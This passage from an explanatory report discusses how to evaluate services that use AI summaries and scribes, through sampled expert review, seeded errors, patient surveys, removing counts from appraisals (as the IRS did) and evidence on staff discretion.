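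Its later check of 203 live summaries is informative even though they were a tiny share of the total, because a sample's precision depends on how many files people read and hardly at all on the share they make up. In the sample, 22% failed the first stage. If specialists picked the 203 at random, the rate across all summaries was probably between 16% and 28%. The sample is far too small to show whether the tool does worse with, say, Eritrean applicants than with Afghan ones.

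### Checking the reviewers

Reviewers also make mistakes and disagree, as they did when grading notes for the NHS scribe evaluation. Two reviewers who each flagged a tenth of the files at random would still agree on about 82% of them, because most files would get no flag from either. High agreement therefore means little unless it is well above what chance would produce.

Putting a fixed number of mistakes into copies of files and mixing the copies with the other files shows how much reviewers miss. Taylor's foreman did this with defective steel balls. Airports use software that adds pictures of guns and knives to X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener stops the bag.

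Suppose a council plants 20 errors and its reviewers catch 12, or 60%. If they also find 30 genuine errors, the total number of genuine errors is probably about 30 ÷ 0.6, or 50. With only 20 planted errors, that estimate is rough, and anything from 38 to 78 would be plausible.

Missed errors also make a comparison harder. At a 60% catch rate, true error rates of 5% and 10% look like 3% and 6%, and the council needs about 745 files in each group instead of 430. If reviewers catch fewer errors in AI drafts than in handwritten notes, perhaps because the drafts are fluent, the comparison will favour the AI. The council should seed both kinds of file and work out the catch rate for each.

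The seeded errors have to resemble the mistakes that matter. A wrong date of birth is easy to plant and easy to spot. If an AI summary leaves out a second detention, it still reads well, and a reviewer can find the omission only by comparing the summary with the transcript. A council that seeds only wrong dates will overestimate how well its reviewers catch serious errors.

Expert review mostly protects judgment, because a reviewer can see whether the evidence supports the conclusion. It can also protect part of legitimacy if the reviewer checks whether the letter gives reasons that fit the case. It does less for care, because a reviewer cannot see the empty fridge that a hurried visitor failed to notice. AI scribes could help because they record the conversation. If clients agree and the council keeps the recordings long enough, a reviewer could listen for what the visitor did not ask.

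### Asking the people served

The largest survey of this kind is HCAHPS, the Hospital Consumer Assessment of Healthcare Providers and Systems, which American hospitals send to a random sample of patients within six weeks of discharge. Most of its questions are about what happened, such as how often nurses listened carefully, and patients answer on a scale from "never" to "always". Medicare began publishing the results in 2008. It now holds back 2% of hospitals' basic payments and redistributes the money according to a performance score, a quarter of which is based on patients' experience.

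Patients' answers do carry information about treatment. In 2011 William Boulding and colleagues found that hospitals with higher scores readmitted fewer heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia patients within 30 days, even after allowing for how well they followed clinical guidelines. A patient who did not understand her discharge instructions can say so, and she is also more likely to return.

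Satisfaction is a poorer guide to safety. Joshua Fenton and colleagues followed about 52,000 American adults and reported in 2012 that the quarter most satisfied with their doctors were 26% more likely to die than the least satisfied quarter. They adjusted for health, but very ill people may grow close to their doctors in ways that no adjustment captures, so pleasing patients may not have caused the extra deaths. Still, the finding shows that a hospital should not use a satisfaction score instead of counting deaths or missed diagnoses.

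Tying payment to the survey gave hospitals reasons to game it. For most questions, the payment formula counts only the share of patients who answer "always", so a hospital gains nothing by moving someone from "never" to "usually". Medicare forbids hospitals from asking for particular answers, but staff can work the survey's wording into conversation, telling a patient that they "always" want to explain things clearly. Doctors also complained that questions about pain control pushed them to prescribe opioids. Medicare said it knew of no study showing this, but it dropped the pain questions from the payment formula starting in 2018.

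Only about a quarter of the patients who receive the survey have answered it in recent years. Hospitals also leave out patients who die and those who go on to a nursing home, who are often the frailest. Suppose a service treats 700 people well and 300 badly, and 40% of the first group reply but only 20% of the second. Then 82% of the replies are favourable, although only 70% of patients were treated well. If the service gets worse and treats 400 of the 1,000 badly, the score falls to 75%, so the survey still shows most of the decline. But if badly treated people also become discouraged and only 12% of them reply, the score rises to 83%.

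When many people don't answer a survey, the usual remedy is to phone perhaps 100 of them and see whether their replies differ from those already received. At 20 minutes per person, including failed calls, this takes about 33 hours. The NHS evaluation of scribes, in which about three in ten patients answered, could have used such a check.

Patient-reported outcomes concern patients' health, not how staff treated them. Since 2009 the NHS in England has asked people having certain operations to describe their pain and movement before surgery and again some months later. Nearly all hip replacement patients reported an improvement. In groin hernia surgery, which the NHS dropped from the scheme in 2017, only about half of patients reported better general health, though many had been fairly well to begin with. A count of operations would not show this difference. An outcome survey for an AI scribe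 might ask, six months after an assessment, whether the client can now wash, cook and get out of the house.

For benefits and asylum, the answers that matter most come from people the office has refused. An office could ask them whether the letter explained the decision, whether they had a chance to correct the record, and whether they knew how to appeal. Asking whether they are satisfied would mostly measure disappointment at the refusal. The office could then compare the answers for refusals made with and without AI.

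### Taking enforcement figures out of appraisals

A more drastic approach, tried at the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), is to remove the number from staff appraisals by law. A count could do serious damage in tax collection, because a revenue officer judged by dollars collected has a reason to seize a plumber's van even when a payment plan would let the plumber keep working and pay.

American law already barred the IRS from using enforcement figures to appraise staff before the 1998 reform, but the ban did not work well. In each quarter of fiscal years 1996 and 1997, IRS directors certified that there were few violations. *IRS Personnel Administration* (1998), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, estimated that 9% of workers had received evaluations that broke the agency's guidance, and found that many more believed managers took enforcement figures into account. Government Executive's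 *IRS managers said to misuse performance measures* (1998) described the certifications as paper exercises. Amazon employees similarly suspected that managers took token counts into account.

In late 1997 taxpayers told the US Senate that IRS staff had harassed them, and in July 1998 Congress passed a reform act. Section 1204 bars managers from using records of enforcement results, such as dollars collected or the number of seizures, to evaluate employees or set quotas. It also requires them to evaluate every employee on the "fair and equitable treatment of taxpayers" and to certify each quarter whether anyone has broken the ban.

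Managers may still read an individual case and judge whether the employee handled it sensibly. For example, a manager may tell an officer that seizing a van was a mistake, but may not praise her for collecting $2 million. The law therefore replaced the count with something close to expert review.

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration audits compliance with the ban every year. For its *Fiscal Year 2025 Statutory Audit of Compliance With Legal Guidelines* (2025), auditors searched 3,598 appraisal files for risky phrases. They found 766, read each one in context, and identified no banned statistics. Earlier audits had found 12, 13 and 7 violations for fiscal years 2021 to 2023. The latest audit covered three units with about a tenth of the 37,062 staff under the ban, and did not include the largest enforcement division.

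Records for the fairness standard are worse. In a random sample of 142 files, 29 lacked paperwork showing that managers had given employees the standard and that employees had acknowledged it. Managers had marked six employees "not applicable". The IRS defends this, but TIGTA does not accept it because it thinks all IRS work affects taxpayers. These audits check forms, which do not show whether anyone was treated fairly.

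Enforcement fell sharply around the time of the reform. The figures below come from TIGTA's *Evaluation of Reduction in the Internal Revenue Service's Compliance Activities* (2000). A lien is a legal claim on a debtor's property, and a levy takes money from a bank account or wages.

| Fiscal year | Liens | Levies | Seizures | Enforcement revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1996 | 750,225 | 3,108,926 | 10,449 | $38.0 billion |
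| 1997 | 543,613 | 3,659,417 | 10,090 | $37.2 billion |
| 1998 | 382,755 | 2,503,409 | 2,307 | $35.2 billion |
| 1999 | 167,867 | 504,403 | 161 | $32.9 billion |

Face-to-face audits also fell by 49%, from 775,000 to 392,000. The Senate hearings are a more likely cause of the 77% fall in seizures in fiscal year 1998 than staff ceasing to enforce the law once nobody counted it. That fiscal year ended on 30 September, so most of the fall came before Congress had passed the act.

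Later falls in enforcement had many causes. TIGTA mainly blamed the act's new requirements for liens, levies and seizures, and the procedures the IRS adopted to meet them. The agency had also lost about a fifth of its auditors and collectors, moved others to answering taxpayers' questions, and trained nearly everyone in 71 new taxpayer rights. Another section made some kinds of misconduct grounds for dismissal, including seizing property without the required approval. An officer who feared losing her job had good reason not to seize the van, whatever was in her appraisal. In 2005 the IRS commissioner announced that levies and liens were back at their earlier levels, although section 1204 had been in force throughout.

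It is also unclear how much revenue the IRS lost because enforcement fell. Taxpayer Advocate Service's *IRS Collection Performance* (2015), by the official who represents taxpayers inside the agency, reports that levies dropped from 3.66 million in 1997 to 220,000 in 2000, while the money collected on overdue tax stayed at $29.9 billion. Between 2010 and 2014, levies fell by 45% and liens by 51%, while collections rose by 14%, or 1.7% after inflation. Much of the money came from people who paid after a letter or agreed to pay in instalments.

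The Advocate's figure leaves out some of the damage. Enforcement revenue, which also includes money from audits, fell by 13%, and the extra tax that auditors recommended on individual returns fell from $7.6 billion to $4.4 billion. The economy was also booming, which may have helped people pay old debts. Levies had mostly been a poor proxy for money collected, but the loss of audits probably let some people get away with underpaying.

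The IRS could not tell whether honest taxpayers had started to cheat. It used to audit every line of a random sample of returns, but the last round covered returns for 1988. It cancelled the next one, planned for 1994, because of the cost and because taxpayers would find it intrusive. So when the agency stopped relying on enforcement counts, it had no sample review to replace them. A company that takes AI use out of appraisals would have the same problem if it did not look at the work itself.

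### Leaving more to staff

Removing a productivity measure gives staff more freedom only if managers do not replace it with closer supervision. Evidence from Nigeria's civil service suggests that this freedom matters. Rasul and Rogger (2018), in *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery*, combined independent engineers' assessments of progress on 4,700 public projects with a survey of managers in the organisations responsible. Organisations that gave officials more autonomy completed more of their projects, while those that relied more on incentives and monitoring completed fewer.

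The result is a correlation, and other differences between organisations may explain it. For example, an organisation with capable staff may trust them and finish its projects, while one with a history of missing money may monitor everyone and finish little. Completion also measures quantity, so the engineers could tell whether a clinic had a roof, but not whether its patients got better care. Because the engineers were independent, the completion figure is harder to game than one the officials reported themselves.

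Rasul et al. (2017) repeated the work in Ghana's civil service, with different measures of both management and results, and again found that autonomy was associated with effectiveness. The Nigerian finding is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of the data, but the Ghanaian study also compares organisations, so it does not establish causation.

*When Reporting Undermines Performance* (Honig, 2018) examines when discretion helps, using success ratings for more than 9,000 aid projects that nine agencies ran in 140 countries between 1994 and 2013. Honig's argument starts from what field staff know but cannot easily prove to head office. For example, an aid worker running a youth training scheme may sense that the minister backing it is about to lose his job. She can start to involve career civil servants so that the scheme survives his departure. But if her agency judges her on the number of young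 people trained this quarter, she has little reason to do so, and she may need permission that comes too late.

Honig scored each agency's autonomy, mainly from surveys of how donors behaved, and used an index of state fragility to measure how unpredictable each country was. Every agency did worse in more fragile countries, but the drop was smaller for agencies with more autonomy. On a scale from 1 to 6, the least autonomous agency's projects would score over half a point lower in a country like Nigeria than in one like Armenia.

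This shows that discretion becomes more valuable as conditions become less predictable, but not how unpredictable they must be before discretion works better than control. Agencies graded their own projects by their own standards, so Honig could compare each agency only with itself and could not tell whether an autonomous agency did better than a controlled one in Armenia. He also studied only nine agencies, so something else the autonomous ones had in common could explain the pattern.

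Honig expects control to work better than discretion where a target matches the aim closely or where everyone should get the same treatment, and he notes that discretion leaves more room for prejudice. IGC's *Choices, choices*, a blog post on his book, adds that his case for discretion depends on motivated staff, which makes hiring crucial.

His account suggests that a benefits office should set firm rules for checking a claimant's address but let the officer decide whether a son in intensive care is a "good reason" for missing a deadline. The office would also have to watch for claimants with the same story getting different answers, because unequal treatment damages legitimacy. Discretion therefore needs review of samples more than quotas do.

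### What these methods cost and where AI users have tried them

Organisations using AI tried parts of all four approaches in 2025 and 2026, mostly on a small scale.

| Approach | Use with AI | Main cost | Good it best protects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert review | The Home Office graded decisions from its pilots and checked live summaries in 2026 | Hundreds of hours of skilled staff time | Judgment |
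| Users' reports | The NHS scribe evaluation surveyed patients, parents and carers | Chasing people who do not answer | Care, and legitimacy if refused applicants are included |
| No counts in appraisals | Amazon told staff that token use would not affect their reviews | Managers lose a quick sign that someone is struggling | Judgment |
| Staff discretion | Dumfries and Galloway did not use its scribe to raise caseloads or cut costs | Smaller cash savings and less consistent treatment | Care and judgment |

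For a council already using a scribe, the cheapest of these options is to leave the saved time with its social workers. This is also the hardest to defend to a finance team, because the council can show no cash saving and needs other evidence. A sample of files and a survey would provide it. The Chinese firm that halved its compulsory AI queries could have used a similar sample to choose how many to require.
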